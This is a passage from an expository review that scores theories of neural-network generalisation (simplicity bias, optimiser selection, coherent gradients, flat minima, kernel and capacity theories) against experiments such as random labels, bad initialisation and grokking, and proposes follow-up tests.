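| **Simplicity and volume:** the parameter-function map supplies most of the bias | Predicted | Compatible +1 | Contradicted | Compatible | Untested | Untested |
| **Optimiser:** gradient descent selects good solutions from those that fit | Compatible | Compatible +1 | Predicted | Compatible | Untested | Untested |
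| **Coherent gradients:** agreement between examples makes training generalise | Predicted | Compatible | Untested | Untested | Compatible | Contradicted |

Adding up the marks would be misleading, because three of the four findings that contradict capacity do so for the same reason. With random labels, a bad start and grokking, the gap changes while the capacity stays the same. Width contradicts it for a different reason: the VC dimension grows with the number of weights, but the error usually does not, as Valle-Pérez and Louis note.

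The random-label column has the most entries, but it separates only capacity from the other theories, and even its "predicted" marks need careful interpretation. Chatterjee and Zielinski measure agreement between examples with α, the average dot product of two examples' gradients over all pairs (including each example with itself), divided by the average squared length of a gradient. In their toy model with four training examples, α is 0.625 when the examples share a useful feature and 0.25 when they don't. It also differs between real and random labels in several image classifiers. But they found that α for a whole network can be high on random labels too, because the later layers' gradients agree while other layers do the memorising. Without a rule for choosing which layers to measure, either result could be made to fit the theory.

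Coherent gradients is marked "compatible" with bad starts for a similar reason. Its argument for stability assumes that the starting weights do not depend on the training data. Liu and colleagues started from weights already trained on the same images, so the assumption fails and the theory makes no firm prediction. The assumption was part of the original argument, so invoking it does not count as making an exception.

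### The columns that separate the survivors

The column on random sampling is the most useful for comparing theories that survived the random-label experiment, because it records a contradiction for one theory and a successful prediction for its direct rival. Louis (2024) distinguishes two hypotheses that critics often treat as one. The first is that the parameter-function map strongly favours simple functions, and that this helps networks generalise. The second is that the map is the primary source of inductive bias, and the optimiser adds only small corrections. Peleg and Hein's result counts against the second, because SGD's advantage over random sampling was too large to call a small correction.

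The evidence still supports a preference for simple functions, because the same randomly sampled networks did far better than chance. The contradiction is also narrow, because the training sets were tiny and, in Pakman and colleagues' experiments, SGD's advantage generally shrank with more data. Valle-Pérez and Louis separate the question of why large networks generalise at all from that of how to improve a network that already generalises well. The map may account for much of the first, and the optimiser for most of the second. To choose between the rival theories at ordinary scale, researchers would need a way to sample networks that fit tens of thousands of images.

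The grokking column tests a prediction by Chatterjee and Zielinski, who write that a generalisation gap that shrinks during training would reveal "an interesting limitation of the theory". In Varma and colleagues' network, the gap shrank from very large to almost nothing long after the network had fitted its training data.

Defenders of the theory could reply that the learning rate may have been too large, but nobody can judge that without a stated threshold. They could also point to weight decay, which Chatterjee and Zielinski describe as a background force that pulls every weight towards zero, so that only changes supported by many examples survive. That force could slowly erase what the network had memorised and leave the general rule. This would fit their mechanism but contradict their prediction, so the theory would need an exception for weight decay. The exception may not be enough,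 because grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay. An experimenter could train without weight decay at a series of ever smaller learning rates and check whether the gap still shrinks.

The kernel theory's contradiction in this column is less certain because it relies on Kumar and colleagues' account, in which the network generalises when it stops behaving like its initial kernel. If that account is right, the contradiction is the same failure as in the previous column, and a scorer should count the two as roughly one.

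### Why the flat-minima row is so empty

Despite years of research on flat minima, no evidence supports giving the hypothesis any mark in four of the six columns. In 2020, Valle-Pérez and Louis judged that flatness responded correctly to the data, the size of the training set and the optimiser. But most of this evidence is correlations across networks trained with different settings, which give little idea of what the hypothesis predicts for a particular intervention, such as starting from bad weights. There was also no theorem to explain why the sharpness measure that best tracked the generalisation gap did so.

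The hypothesis also leaves the simplest case unexplained. Chatterjee and Zielinski point out that in linear regression with a squared loss, the curvature is the same at every setting of the weights. In their toy model, the solution that uses the shared feature and the solution that ignores it are equally flat, but only the first helps predict new examples. They argue that generalisation depends on whether the minima for different examples coincide. A network can generalise better when the examples have sharp minima in the same place than when they have shallow minima in different places.

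Two of the missing cells would take fairly little work to fill. Liu and colleagues' method produces pairs of networks with the same architecture and perfect training accuracy but very different test accuracy. The flat-minima hypothesis predicts that the network with lower test accuracy is sharper. Peleg and Hein's method allows a similar comparison between SGD and random sampling. The experimenter would have to choose the measure of sharpness before looking at the results, and rescaling the layers should not affect it. The prediction may hold, since Scherlis and Belrose found that networks trained to fail on held-out images occupied smaller regions of weight space. If the worse networks were flatter, supporters of the hypothesis would have to give up the general claim or add an exception.
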